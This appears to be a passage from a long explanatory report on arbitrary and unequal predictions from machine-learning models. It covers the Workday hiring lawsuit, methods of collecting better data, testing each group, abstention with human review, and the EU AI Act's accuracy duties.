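The reported claims are about consistent bias and its effects across many employers, and do not depend on whether another random seed would have changed anyone's result. The hypothetical employer would be hard to sue on the same theory because it selects the same proportion of both groups.

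The judge, Rita Lin, rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that seem neutral but disproportionately harm a protected group. She also accepted that Workday could plausibly be its customers' "agent", because they may have delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to it, as Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains. In June 2026 she also let claims under California law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood note in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under that law Workday can be directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf.

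In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for people over 40 to join a collective age-discrimination claim. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she reasoned that common evidence could show whether the system disadvantaged them, even if employers weighed its recommendations differently. More than 15,000 people have joined.

The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to bring other claims as a class action. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined the collective. It also says that two companies built the three disputed features using different data, and that each customer chooses whether to turn them on and how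 to configure them.

If that is right, applicants may have faced many different systems, and a rejection by one employer would be a weaker sign of how the next would respond. If the features work much the same way for every employer, the case is closer to the exclusion that Creel and Hellman worry about. Workday adds that applicants reported the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This would suggest that the features weren't the cause, but the court has not yet ruled on these arguments or on whether the tools discriminate.

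The case also shows how hard unequal arbitrariness could be to prove. In June 2026 the court ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Someone challenging the effect of a random seed would need predictions from several versions of the same model, and the vendor may never have trained those versions. Federal regulators are unlikely to take up the question, because an April 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to stop using disparate impact in civil-rights enforcement. Private lawsuits can continue, and Lin will hear both pending motions in *Mobley* on March 9, 2027.

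## Collecting more and better data

An employer that could make its predictions for a group more stable by gathering better data at a reasonable cost has little excuse for not doing so. If predictions vary because the data include few of the group's members, adding records of more members should help. But if the records omit important facts or contain the wrong outcomes, adding more records like them will mostly make the model's mistakes more consistent.

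### Bias, variance and noise in each group

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) divides the gap in error between two groups into parts that call for different remedies. It defines these parts using two hypothetical predictions for each person. The first is the majority prediction of many models, each trained on a new sample of the same size. The second is the best prediction anyone could make from the recorded facts.

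- Bias is the error that arises when the majority prediction differs from the best one. A more flexible kind of model can reduce it.
- Variance reflects how often a single model departs from the majority. More records from the group usually reduce it.
- Noise is the error that even the best prediction would make. Only new facts about each person can reduce it.

The gap between groups 0 and 1 is then

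gap in error = |(noise₀ − noise₁) + (bias₀ − bias₁) + (variance₀ − variance₁)|

Variance is closely related to self-consistency. If one in five models differs from the majority on a case, two models agree about it 68% of the time (1 − 2 × 0.2 × 0.8). But the variance term for a whole group can be small even when the group's predictions are very arbitrary, because models that differ from the majority add errors where the majority is right and reduce them where it is wrong. Suppose there is no noise, the majority is right about half of a group and wrong about the other half, and one in five models differs from the majority on each person. The two effects cancel and the variance term is zero, although everyone's self-consistency is only 0.68.

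Chen and colleagues point out that most methods for equalising error rates offset a difference in noise by adding bias or variance. Some do this by randomly changing a share of one group's predictions, which makes the decisions more arbitrary. Better data could narrow the gap in error rates without adding this arbitrariness.

### Whether more people would help

Bias and noise are hard to measure directly, so Chen and colleagues use learning curves, which plot a group's error against the number of training records. To draw one, a developer trains models on random subsets of different sizes, tests them on people held back from training, and fits a formula such as

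error = floor + a ÷ nᵇ

Here n is the number of records, and a and b describe how fast the error falls. The floor is the error from noise and any bias that would remain with unlimited records of the same kind.

If the error follows the curve 0.15 + 1/√n, where n is the number of people in the data, increasing n from 100 to 400 cuts the error from 0.25 to 0.20, but adding more people can never bring it below 0.15. The table compares three invented groups, two of which share this curve.

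| Group | Records now | Error now | Error with four times the records | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 0.16 | 0.155 | 0.15 |
| B | 100 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| C | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.245 | 0.24 |

The model is wrong about a quarter of the people in each of groups B and C. Adding 300 records for B would remove half of that group's avoidable error, but adding 30,000 for C would make almost no difference, so the developer should instead spend the money on recording new facts about the people in C or trying another kind of model.

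The floor is hardest to estimate for small groups, because their curves are still falling steeply where the data run out. A developer with 100 records from a group has to guess the shape of the curve from even smaller subsets. The forecast also depends on new records coming from the same population as the old ones.

When Chen and colleagues tried the method on the Adult income data, their random forests missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut the gap in missed high earners by 40%, and the fitted curves suggest that about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data. The models also wrongly labelled 11.1% of low-earning men as high earners, compared with 3.3% of low-earning women. Larger training sets made these errors less common, but the predicted gap with unlimited data was still about 8 points,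 so more records of the same kind would apparently not narrow it.

Small groups do not always have the highest error. In the same paper's experiment on 25,879 intensive-care patients, the models predicted deaths most accurately for Hispanic patients, who were 3.4% of the total, and least accurately for patients listed as "other", who were 14.8%. A developer who collected more data for the smallest groups first would have put Hispanic patients ahead of the group with the highest error.

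### Recording more about each person

When the error floor is high, Chen and colleagues suggest looking for the kinds of people where error rates differ most between groups. In the income data, the models missed 41.2% of high-earning women in executive and managerial jobs, compared with 15.7% of high-earning men in those jobs. The gap was much smaller in other occupations, where they missed 54.3% of high-earning women and 46.1% of high-earning men. "Manager" may cover a wider range of jobs for women than for men, so recording more specific job titles could help. Among the intensive-care patients, error rates for people with cancer ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, so cancer records would be a sensible place to look for missing facts.

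Adding rent and bank records to thin credit files can give a model more information about people with little credit history. But new data helps a group only if it is informative about that group. Recording job titles in more detail won't help people who are paid informally, and it could widen the gap if it mainly improves predictions for everyone else.

### Dividing a sample between groups

A developer who can afford a fixed number of new records has to decide whose to collect. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model the error in group g as

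error = σ² ÷ n_gᵖ + τ² ÷ n^q + δ

The first term falls as the number of records from that group (n_g) grows, the second falls as the total number (n) grows, and δ is the floor. The constants σ and τ show how much each kind of record matters, and p and q how quickly returns diminish. If p and q are the same for every group, overall error is lowest when each group's share of the sample is proportional to

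(γσ²)^(1/(p+1))

where γ is the group's share of the population.

Suppose a small group makes up 10% of the population, p is 1, and σ² is 10 for both groups. The developer can collect 1,000 records. The table shows the first term of the error, in percentage points, because only that term depends on how the developer divides the sample.

| Records from small group | Records from large group | Error, small group | Error, large group | Average over population |
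|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 250 | 750 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 500 | 500 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The best split for the population as a whole gives the small group 25% of the sample, two and a half times its share of the population. Each additional record from a group helps less than the one before, so the 900th record from the large group helps much less than the 101st from the small one. Even a developer who cares only about average accuracy should therefore oversample the small group.

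Rolf and colleagues found that groups differ in how much their predictions improve with records from their own members. In a task with photographs of animals and vehicles, nearly all of each group's improvement came from its own images. For predictions of income, course completion and book ratings, the total number of records mattered more. When a group was nearly absent from the data, giving extra weight to its existing records sometimes helped, but less than collecting a sample with a better mix of groups. For book ratings, the extra weight made predictions worse.

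Researchers also tested whether a small pilot sample can show how to divide a larger one. Using 2,500 reviews each of history and fantasy books, they estimated the split that would minimise error in whichever genre had the higher error. On average, this split worked better than an equal or proportional one, without increasing overall error. But for a new dataset of 40,000 reviews, estimates of the best share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82% across ten pilots, so relying on a single pilot would make the choice of split arbitrary.

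Before collecting more data, developers can use a check from *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* that measures how far apart two groups are in a model's internal representation, comparing only people with the same outcome. The distance runs from 0, when the model represents the groups identically, to 1. If the distance is at most ε and the developer retrains only the model's last layer, changing the groups' shares of the training data can alter a group's accuracy by at most 2ε more than it alters overall accuracy. For a distance of 0.01, that limit is two percentage points.

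The paper applied this to two large models for reading medical scans. Balancing the training data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing it by the angle of the image or the type of procedure raised average accuracy within those groups by about three points. A hospital with a limited budget might therefore do better to collect more scans of an unusual type than more scans of patients from an underrepresented race. That conclusion applies to these models and broad categories, and the paper warns against using it to justify not investing in data on marginalised groups.

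### Records from somewhere else

Often the only extra records available come from another place, where the same facts may mean something different. The lender in the earlier example refuses any group whose recorded default rate is above 25%. With 100 records from a group whose true rate is 20%, it wrongly refuses the group about 9% of the time. If it buys 900 more records from a region where people with the same files default at a rate of 35%, the combined rate will be about 33.5%, and the lender will refuse the group practically every time. Self-consistency will rise from 0.84 to practically 1, but the refusals will be wrong because the group's true rate is still 20%.

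Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, found milder versions of this problem in records from 12 American hospitals. They trained models to predict which intensive-care patients would die, then added data from other hospitals. Adding one hospital's records raised the AUC by 0.08 at a second hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at a third.

One way to decide which hospitals to combine is to train a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart. If it can do little better than guess, the hospitals are similar. This worked fairly well at hospital 199, where the prediction model's AUC rose from 0.842 with the hospital's own data to 0.855 after adding data from the three most similar hospitals, but fell to 0.826 after adding data from the three least similar. Differences in patients' age, sex and race did not reliably predict whether one hospital's data would work at another.

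Results for groups within a hospital were much less consistent. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 58% to 83% at one hospital, but lowered it from 75% to 50% at hospital 199. Shen and colleagues suspect that small samples caused this. Hospital 199 had only 42 Black patients among more than 2,500, so a test set of 400 would include about seven, and a 25-point drop would mean wrong predictions for about two more of them.

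*Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026), a follow-up with the same hospitals, casts doubt on simple rules for choosing data to help a particular group. The study started with 1,000 patients from one hospital and added 1,000 from another. For Black patients, accuracy rose on average by 4.2 percentage points with the best choice of added hospital and by 0.6 with the median choice, but fell by 4.1 with the worst. Neither the number of patients added from a group nor the change in the group's share of the data reliably predicted whether accuracy for that group would improve. Choosing hospitals where the group's records looked similar did not reliably help either.

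Some of this spread is probably chance. An average test set would include about 60 Black patients, so a difference of four points is only two or three people. The best and worst of many noisy results will also differ even if every hospital's data are equally useful. Tan and colleagues averaged over five splits of the data, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. Their results are stronger evidence that the effect of added data on a group is hard to predict than that added data do much harm.

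One proposal is to check whether the model predicts the outcome about as often as it occurs in each group. If the outcome occurs in 10% of a group and the model predicts it for 4%, at least 6% of the predictions must be wrong. Adding a data source that closes this difference tended to improve accuracy, partly because the difference sets a minimum error rate. However, developers need reliable test records from the group to measure the difference, and those records may be missing.

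Tan and colleagues also recalibrated the scores after training, and concluded that combining this with a good choice of data usually works best. But recalibration increased the harm from the worst choice of data, from 4.1 to 5.9 points for Black patients and from 3.4 to 13.0 points for patients listed as "other".

Leaving data out sometimes improves a model. Rolf and colleagues trained a skin-cancer model on 16,965 images, of which 7,401 came from a single study that contained only harmless lesions. Removing that study shrank the training set by 44% but raised the AUC on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905.

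### Copied and synthetic records

Developers who can't find more members of a small group sometimes copy the records they have, or train a model to generate similar ones. Suppose a dataset has 50 people from a group whose true default rate is 20%. An estimate based on them will typically be off by about 5.7 percentage points. If the developer generates 450 more records from those 50, the 500 records appear to support an estimate with a typical error of 1.8 points. The typical error is still at least 5.7 points, because the generated records add no information about the group beyond what the original 50 contain.

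Synthetic records can also hide this arbitrariness. Models retrained on the 500 synthetic records with new random seeds might agree almost perfectly, even though starting with 50 different people would have produced different predictions. To detect this, researchers have to resample the original people and generate new synthetic records each time. A generator trained on data from other groups or places adds information, but it carries the same risk as using records from another hospital.

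*An Experimental Study on the Rashomon Effect of Balancing Methods* (2024) found that techniques for balancing the number of rare and common outcomes in a dataset increased predictive multiplicity. Marx and colleagues used such a technique when they copied the records of people rearrested for violent crimes. The 2024 experiments balanced outcomes rather than demographic groups, so the result may not apply to synthetic records of an underrepresented group. The result is still a reason to check whether predictions are stable after any balancing, even if accuracy has improved.

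### Missing labels

Most predictive models can't be trained on records without outcomes, and determining those outcomes can take the most work. In Catalonia, staff had to decide by hand whether each released prisoner had reoffended. A return to prison was not enough evidence, because courts are slow and a person may return to serve a sentence for a crime committed before their first sentence. The training set for the RisCanvi risk-assessment system was therefore small and often outdated.

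Singh and Castillo turned the legal rules into a program. Researchers at the Catalan justice department checked random samples of its labels and explained the mistakes. The two teams repeated this until the labels matched. Singh and Castillo then checked the program against existing labels for every release from 2010 to 2015. The program produced 17 times as many labelled releases as there were in RisCanvi's training set. The table compares the old system with two kinds of model trained on the new labels, all tested on people released in 2019.

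| | RisCanvi | Points system | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.5% | 64.6% | 63.6% |
| Balanced accuracy | 55.3% | 70.0% | 70.7% |
| Reoffenders missed | 84.3% | 17.0% | 12.1% |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 5.2% | 43.0% | 46.6% |
| Largest gap between groups, reoffenders missed | 15.0 points | 5.9 points | 5.4 points |
| Largest gap between groups, non-reoffenders flagged | 7.5 points | 2.5 points | 11.4 points |

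Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of reoffenders and non-reoffenders that a model classifies correctly. The new models do much better than RisCanvi on this measure. Their ordinary accuracy is lower, but RisCanvi's figure is unimpressive, since only 29% of the people in the test reoffended and predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right 71% of the time. The new models find most of the reoffenders, but they also flag more than four in ten of the people who did not reoffend.

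The gaps between groups defined by age, sex and nationality mostly narrowed, though the boosted trees had a wider gap than RisCanvi in false alarms. It is unclear how much of this came from the labels, because Singh and Castillo changed the labels and the models at the same time. The points system was also designed to weight errors about reoffenders and non-reoffenders equally, which alone would lead it to flag more people. Training the same model once on the old labels and once on the new ones would separate these effects.

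Even the new labels are incomplete. Someone released in 2017 who had already reoffended could go into the training set, but someone who had not could not yet be labelled a non-reoffender, because they might still reoffend within the five-year limit. Singh and Castillo included 1,958 known reoffenders released between 2015 and 2018 but no non-reoffenders from those years. As a result, about 55% of the people in the training data were reoffenders, almost twice the share in the test data. They kept these records because accuracy was lower without them.

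When a model lacks cultural knowledge, the most useful addition may be information about who made each label. For example, one Tamil word is harmless in one region and insulting in another. Recording each annotator's region would let a filter learn both meanings from the labels it already has.

Annotators also have to recognise a post's meaning, which is a reason to hire native speakers from several regions and backgrounds. Hiring more of them would not remove real disagreement, and a developer would still have to decide whose view should count when nobody knows where the post's author lives.

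### Who bears the cost

Oversampling a small group means collecting data from a larger share of its members. In the example with 1,000 records, suppose the population is 10,000 people. The best split includes 250 of the 1,000 people in the small group but only 750 of the 9,000 in the large one, so each member of the small group is three times as likely to have their data collected. Rolf and colleagues warn that targeted collection can burden people with surveillance or take their data without consent. A group that police already watch closely, for instance, has good reason to object to more record-keeping, even if it would make a risk score more accurate.

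People who contribute their language skills may get little in return. A Quechua linguist told Shahid and colleagues that when her team contacted Google about building Quechua text collections, the company proposed that they work as volunteers. Small companies that had built tools and datasets for low-resource languages said large technology companies often wanted them only if they were free.

Control over existing data is just as unequal. Meta, X and Reddit have restricted researchers' access to posts, and TikTok limited its data service to researchers in the United States and Europe. Some of the researchers whom Shahid and colleagues interviewed gave up studying online abuse in their regions. Others copied posts by hand, surveyed communities or asked people to donate WhatsApp messages, but their datasets were small, inconsistent and often not enough to train a model.

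African researchers have joined grassroots groups such as Masakhane and Tanzanian AI to regain ownership of data produced in their communities. With local control, speakers could decide which texts to share, who labels them and what companies must pay. Local control would not by itself give them access to the posts that platforms hold, so the dataset they own may be carefully made but much smaller than one a platform could build.

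### Whether predictions become more stable

The studies of data collection described here measure changes in error. None compares how often individual predictions flipped before and after the new data arrived. Singh and Castillo found that their models agreed 91% of the time, but they measured this only after relabelling.

The closest evidence comes from Khan and colleagues, who found that income models' scores for the same person varied less as the training set grew. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that predictive multiplicity consistently fell when larger models were more accurate, and barely changed when they were not. Its experiments changed the models rather than the data, so they are only indirect evidence of what better data might do.

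More data from the right population should make predictions more stable, but the gain depends on where people are relative to the cut-off. The benefit could be uneven, as the lender's decisions show.

| True default rate (cut-off 25%) | Self-consistency, 100 records | Self-consistency, 400 records | Self-consistency, 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.84 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 24% | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.98 |

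Collecting 300 more records from each group would almost eliminate arbitrary decisions about the first group, but decisions about the second would remain close to a coin flip.

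## Testing each group and handling unstable predictions

Even after a developer collects more data, predictions for some people will still be nearly arbitrary, as with the group whose default rate is 24% when the cut-off is 25%. The developer can still identify these people, check whether some groups have more of them, and consider whether a model should decide their cases at all.

### A test in four steps

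1. Before looking at any results, choose how much worse than the best model a version can be and still count as equally good. Set a limit for each group as well as for everyone together.
2. Train many versions, giving each its own random seed and its own resample of the training data. Discard those outside the limits.
3. Run the remaining versions on people held back from training. For every group and combination of groups, calculate the arbitrariness rate, pairwise disagreement and error rate.
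4. Report each figure with an interval, the number of people behind it and the number of versions.

Each group needs its own limit because overall accuracy can hide a large loss for a small group, as it did in the experiment with an artificial minority. But a strict limit doesn't work for very small groups. With only 50 people from a group in the test, a 20% error rate has a margin of about 11 points either way, so chance would largely determine which versions the developer keeps.

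The third step includes error rates because versions that agree can all be wrong.

### Varying the data as well as the seed

Changing only the seed can miss much of the instability. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) showed this with artificial data made up of half clear cases and half toss-ups. When 10,000 decision trees were trained on the same 8,000 records, with different seeds and settings such as tree depth, they agreed far too often on the toss-ups. Just 200 trees, each trained on its own random draw of 800 records, came much closer to the right level of disagreement.

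They measured how divided the models were about each person with a conflict ratio:

conflict ratio = (models that give the less common prediction) ÷ (all models)

The ratio is 0 when all models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. A developer can report the share of people whose ratio is above a threshold, such as 0.4. Unlike the arbitrariness rate, this share distinguishes a case where only one model differs from an even split.

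The researchers also used census records to predict who had a job, training 253 trees for each of several ways of varying the data. Resampling one set of 7,000 records showed about as much conflict as drawing 7,000 new records for every tree. More people had a ratio above 0.4 with resampling, but this may be an overestimate because the resamples contained only 2,800 or 4,200 records, and models trained on less data tend to vary more.

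Their tolerance was also loose. The best tree was 77.6% accurate, and they kept every tree within ten percentage points of it. Most developers would prefer a model with 77.6% accuracy to one with 67.6%, and a tighter limit would probably have left less conflict.

A few hundred varied models may be enough to find most conflicting predictions. On a simplified version of the Florida rearrest data, 500 trees gave conflicting predictions for 48% of people. An algorithm that lists every sufficiently accurate tree of a simple kind found more than 2 million trees, which gave conflicting predictions for 52%. However, Marx and colleagues' ordinary linear models missed most of the conflicts that their targeted search found. They had varied the models' settings but not the training data, and their tolerance was one point, not ten. Either difference could explain why their result was so different.

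Precise figures for individuals require more models. *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) derives a formula for how many. With 5,000 retrainings, an estimate of one person's pairwise disagreement will be within 0.04 of the true value at least 95% of the time. With the same number, the margin for 10,000 people at once is about 0.07, so adding people to the test reduces precision only slightly. These are worst-case margins, and typical errors are smaller. By the usual approximation, 100 models are enough to estimate a person's self-consistency to within about 0.10.

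### Small groups and intersections

A group's arbitrariness rate also depends on which of its members happen to be in the test. If the observed rate is r and the test includes n people from the group, the 95% margin is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) ÷ n)

| People from the group in the test | Observed rate | Margin | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30% | 13 points | 17% to 43% |
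| 500 | 30% | 4 points | 26% to 34% |
| 5,000 | 30% | 1 point | 29% to 31% |

Training more models doesn't shrink this margin, because it depends on the number of people. With 50 people, a developer couldn't tell a group with a true rate of 30% from one with 20% or 40%. Reducing the margin to three points would take about 900 people. The formula is unreliable when the observed rate is close to zero. Even if the models agree about all 50 people, the group's true rate could still be as high as 6%.

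Groups defined by several traits quickly become small. A test of 5,000 people might include 500 from a minority, 250 of them women and 50 of those women under 25. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If 20 separate groups all have the same true rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one of their 95% intervals will miss it. A surprising result for one small group is a reason for developers to test more of its members.

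Broden, Simson and Kern (2026), in *Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness*, show why intersections are still worth testing. They built 900 versions of a model that predicts which German jobseekers will stay unemployed for more than a year. Each version could output "yes", "no" or "either", and the researchers calibrated it so that its output would include the true outcome about 90% of the time. The median version achieved 91.1% for non-German jobseekers as a whole, but the median was 92.7% for non-German men and 88.6% for non-German women. The test covered almost 90,000 periods of unemployment, so chance is unlikely to explain much of that gap.

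Results also varied more from version to version for non-German people than for everyone together. This probably overstates the variation between competing models, because half of the versions left all non-German people out of the training data and the comparison included all 900 versions regardless of accuracy.

### What the EU's AI Act may require

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit and policing. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy. Article 11 requires the provider (the company that develops the system) to give regulators technical documentation that includes the system's accuracy for "specific persons". Article 13 requires the provider to give similar information to deployers, the organisations that use the system.

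Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that a provider can't meet these requirements with overall accuracy alone. In their view, if equally accurate models contradict one another about a job applicant, none of them can make a reliable prediction for that person. They recommend that providers supply a tool that calculates the conflict ratio for anyone the system assesses, and that deployers involve a human when the ratio is high.

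The law may require less than this. The Act's full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider could argue that results for each group are enough. Article 13 also requires this information only "when appropriate". Frohnapfel and colleagues present their tool as one possible way to comply and acknowledge that their advice to deployers goes beyond the Act. European standards bodies are working out how providers should measure accuracy, and it is unclear whether their standards will cover individuals.

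A conflict ratio is also a poor measure of accuracy, because it would be zero for the 700 creditworthy people with short credit histories whom every version of the lender's model refused.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act a few days earlier. They will now apply to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review, and to systems built into other products from 2 August 2028, according to the leasing-industry federation Leaseurope. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment also extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. That could make testing easier, because a developer can't compare ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to them.

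### Benchmarks for many languages

Testing a toxicity filter in each language requires suitable text. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks, or standard sets of test cases. Ten measure general language ability and 27 measure safety, such as whether a filter catches hate speech. Nine of the ten ability benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, compared with only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks.

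Averages across languages can hide near-total failure in one of them. On a benchmark made for Singapore, the moderation model WildGuard had an F1 score of 0.79 for Singlish, the local English-based creole, and 0.02 for Tamil. The average of the two, about 0.41, is far from both scores. The Tamil score suggests that the filter missed nearly all the harmful text, and it could do so consistently across random seeds.

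Many benchmarks also can't detect the opposite mistake, because they include no harmless text that a filter might wrongly flag. Seven of the 27 safety benchmarks don't measure these false alarms at all, and only five measure them systematically. One of those five benchmarks tested defences that block statistically unusual text, on the theory that attacks look unusual. These defences blocked 87% of harmless queries in Bengali and 98% of those that mixed languages.

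Mustafa and Wu found that 18 of the 27 safety benchmarks did not account for dialects or language mixtures such as Tanglish. That count is uncertain because, when the second author independently rescored 12 of the 37 benchmarks, the two authors' scores for dialect coverage agreed only slightly more than chance (a kappa of 0.21). They then clarified the definitions and updated the scores.

A language with little data doesn't always get worse results. In one comparison of four languages, the best hate-speech classifier for Bodo, spoken in north-east India, had an F1 score of 0.85, against 0.81 for English. Annotators agreed much more often about the Bodo text, which may have made it easier to classify.

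The review recommends that native speakers write the test cases, that developers publish results for every language, and that tests include dialects and harmless text. None of its nine scoring criteria covers whether a filter makes the same decision after retraining. Developers could check this by running several versions of a filter on the same benchmark, but the results would also be imprecise for languages with few examples. In AfriHate, a hate-speech dataset in 15 African languages, some languages have fewer than 200 hateful examples. An arbitrariness rate of 30% among those examples would have a margin of error of more than six percentage points.

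### Majority votes and abstention

Once a developer knows which predictions are unstable, the simplest response is not to use them. Cooper and colleagues train many models on resampled data, typically 101, and calculate their self-consistency for each person. If self-consistency is at least 0.75, the system gives the majority's prediction. Otherwise it abstains and leaves the decision to another process, usually human review. With 101 models, it abstains when 15 or more disagree with the majority.

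A majority vote without abstention is a good way to make predictions depend less on the random seed. If 60% of seeds produce a "yes" for someone, two models agree only 52% of the time, while two majorities of 101 models agree about 96% of the time. But if the split is close to even, another 101 models could easily produce the opposite majority.

Voting does less to reduce errors caused by which people happen to be in the data, and these errors matter more for small groups. In the earlier example, a lender with a 25% cut-off and 100 records on a group whose true default rate is 20% wrongly refuses the group about 9% of the time. Resampling those 100 records many times and taking the majority decision doesn't help, because the majority follows the default rate in the original records. Abstaining helps, but it creates another difference between small and large groups.

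| Lender's records and method | Approves the group | Sends applicants to a person | Refuses the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 records, majority vote only | 91% | never | 9% |
| 100 records, abstaining below 0.75 | 65% | 34% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 records, either method | practically always | practically never | practically never |

With abstention, the lender almost never refuses the group by mistake, but there is a one-in-three chance that the group's applicants have to wait for a human review. The lender would automatically approve applicants from an equally risky group with 10,000 records, so the extra reviews are due entirely to the group's small share of the data.

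The threshold also brings back some arbitrariness. Estimating self-consistency from 100 models is accurate only to within about 0.10, so someone whose true value is 0.75 might get an automatic decision with one set of models and a human decision with another.

### Results on mortgages and incomes

Cooper and colleagues tested the method with random forests on 244,107 New York mortgage records from 2017. The table shows missed positives (positive cases that the system predicted as negative) as a share of everyone in the group who got a prediction.

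| Applicants | One model | 101 models, with abstention | 101 ensembles, with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | 10.1% | 3.3% | 8.0% |
| Everyone else | 9.4% | 2.2% | 5.8% |
| Gap | 0.7 points | 1.1 points | 2.2 points |

In the last column, each of the 101 voters is itself a majority vote of several models. These voters agree more often, so the system abstains less but makes more mistakes.

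The system abstained about equally often for Hispanic applicants and everyone else, but equal abstention rates evidently don't guarantee equal benefits. Both groups had far fewer missed positives with 101 models, though Hispanic applicants benefited less. They had 7% more missed positives than everyone else with one model, and 50% more with 101 models and abstention.

The improvement also looks larger than it is, because it is measured only on the people for whom the system made a prediction. Suppose a model misses 100 positives among 1,000 people, or 10%. If it abstains on 200 people, including 75 of those it would have missed, it misses 25 of the remaining 800, or 3.1%. But someone still has to decide the other 200 cases, and if human reviewers miss the same 75 people, the total is back to 100.

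On the older Adult income data, a single random forest misclassified 17% of people on average. The 101-model system misclassified 8% of the people for whom it gave a prediction. Among the people for whom it abstained, the error rate was close to 40%, so automatic predictions would have been only somewhat better than guesses. The best argument for abstention is that the system gives up few useful predictions.

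The system abstained more often on men, whose predictions were less stable. The estimates given earlier for each income group imply that it would abstain on roughly 29% of men and 11% of women, and that within each sex it would abstain more often on high earners than on low earners. If a lender used a system like this to look for people with high incomes, many of the applicants waiting for a review would be people the lender wanted to approve.

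Cooper and colleagues rarely saw arbitrariness differ between groups, so they say unequal abstention is uncommon in practice. Where it does occur, they argue, it may be better than giving one group less accurate and more arbitrary predictions. But their evidence comes from comparing broad groups, such as white and non-white people, which can hide a high abstention rate in a smaller group. Even equal abstention rates can be too high to be practical. With random forests and the Florida rearrest data, the system would abstain on about half of both white and non-white defendants.

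### What happens after a model abstains

Broden and colleagues warn that sending uncertain cases to human reviewers can single out underrepresented groups. If a model is less certain about these groups, their members will face more delays, scrutiny and inconsistent judgments while others get quick automatic decisions. Reviewers may also bring back biases that the model was supposed to avoid.

The hypothetical employer with two groups of 1,000 applicants would send 120 people from group B to a reviewer and only 20 from group A. Whether this helps group B depends on what the reviewer can find out. Half of the 120 are qualified, and a reviewer who calls their former employers might be able to tell which half. A reviewer who has only the same application form can't do much better than the model, and may do worse. The 35 qualified people in group A whom every version of the model rejects would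 get no review.

Predictions aren't always more uncertain for minorities. In Broden and colleagues' yes-or-no task, answers of "either" were generally less common for non-German jobseekers than for jobseekers overall. Predictions for non-German women included the true outcome less often than intended, so the greater risk for them may be that a system is overconfident and refers too few of their cases for human review.

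*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* describes the choice as a trade-off between missed errors and unnecessary reviews. Its method sends a case to a person if a small ensemble's vote is close or if slight changes to the input alter the models' predictions. In tests with language models, this caught substantially more errors than checking a single model, with a moderate increase in reviews. But the calculation assumes that reviewers are always right. An organisation can test its reviewers by giving the same cases to two of them and comparing how often they agree about people from each group. It can also record how long people from each group wait for a review.

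### Correcting the models until they agree

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) proposes an alternative to abstention. Its main technique finds the two models that disagree most and tests which does worse on the disputed cases, using held-back records with known outcomes. It then moves that model's predictions towards the true outcomes and the models' average, and repeats the process with the next pair. On several datasets, this brought disagreement close to zero while keeping accuracy competitive.

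A second technique adjusts models that consistently predict too high or too low for similar people. A third changes recorded outcomes to which nearly all the models assign a very low probability. For instance, if someone repaid a loan but the models' average predicted chance of repayment was very low, the technique would relabel that person as a defaulter before retraining.

These techniques could cause problems for small groups. If only ten held-back records cover a dispute between models, chance may determine which model seems worse. Correct labels for a group that follows its own pattern can also look like errors when the models were trained mostly on other people, and changing those labels could erase the evidence that the group is different. Agreement between the corrected models doesn't show that the result is stable. To test stability, a developer would have to repeat the whole procedure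 with new samples of training and held-back data.

### When fairness methods add arbitrariness

Many developers adjust their models to equalise error rates between groups. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, found that this can make individual predictions less stable. They trained random forests with different seeds to predict American high-school students' performance, and the forests mostly agreed. After a fairness adjustment, predictions were still consistent for about half the students, but for 20% they were close to a coin flip. Accuracy fell only slightly and the gap between groups narrowed, so the usual checks would have shown an improvement.

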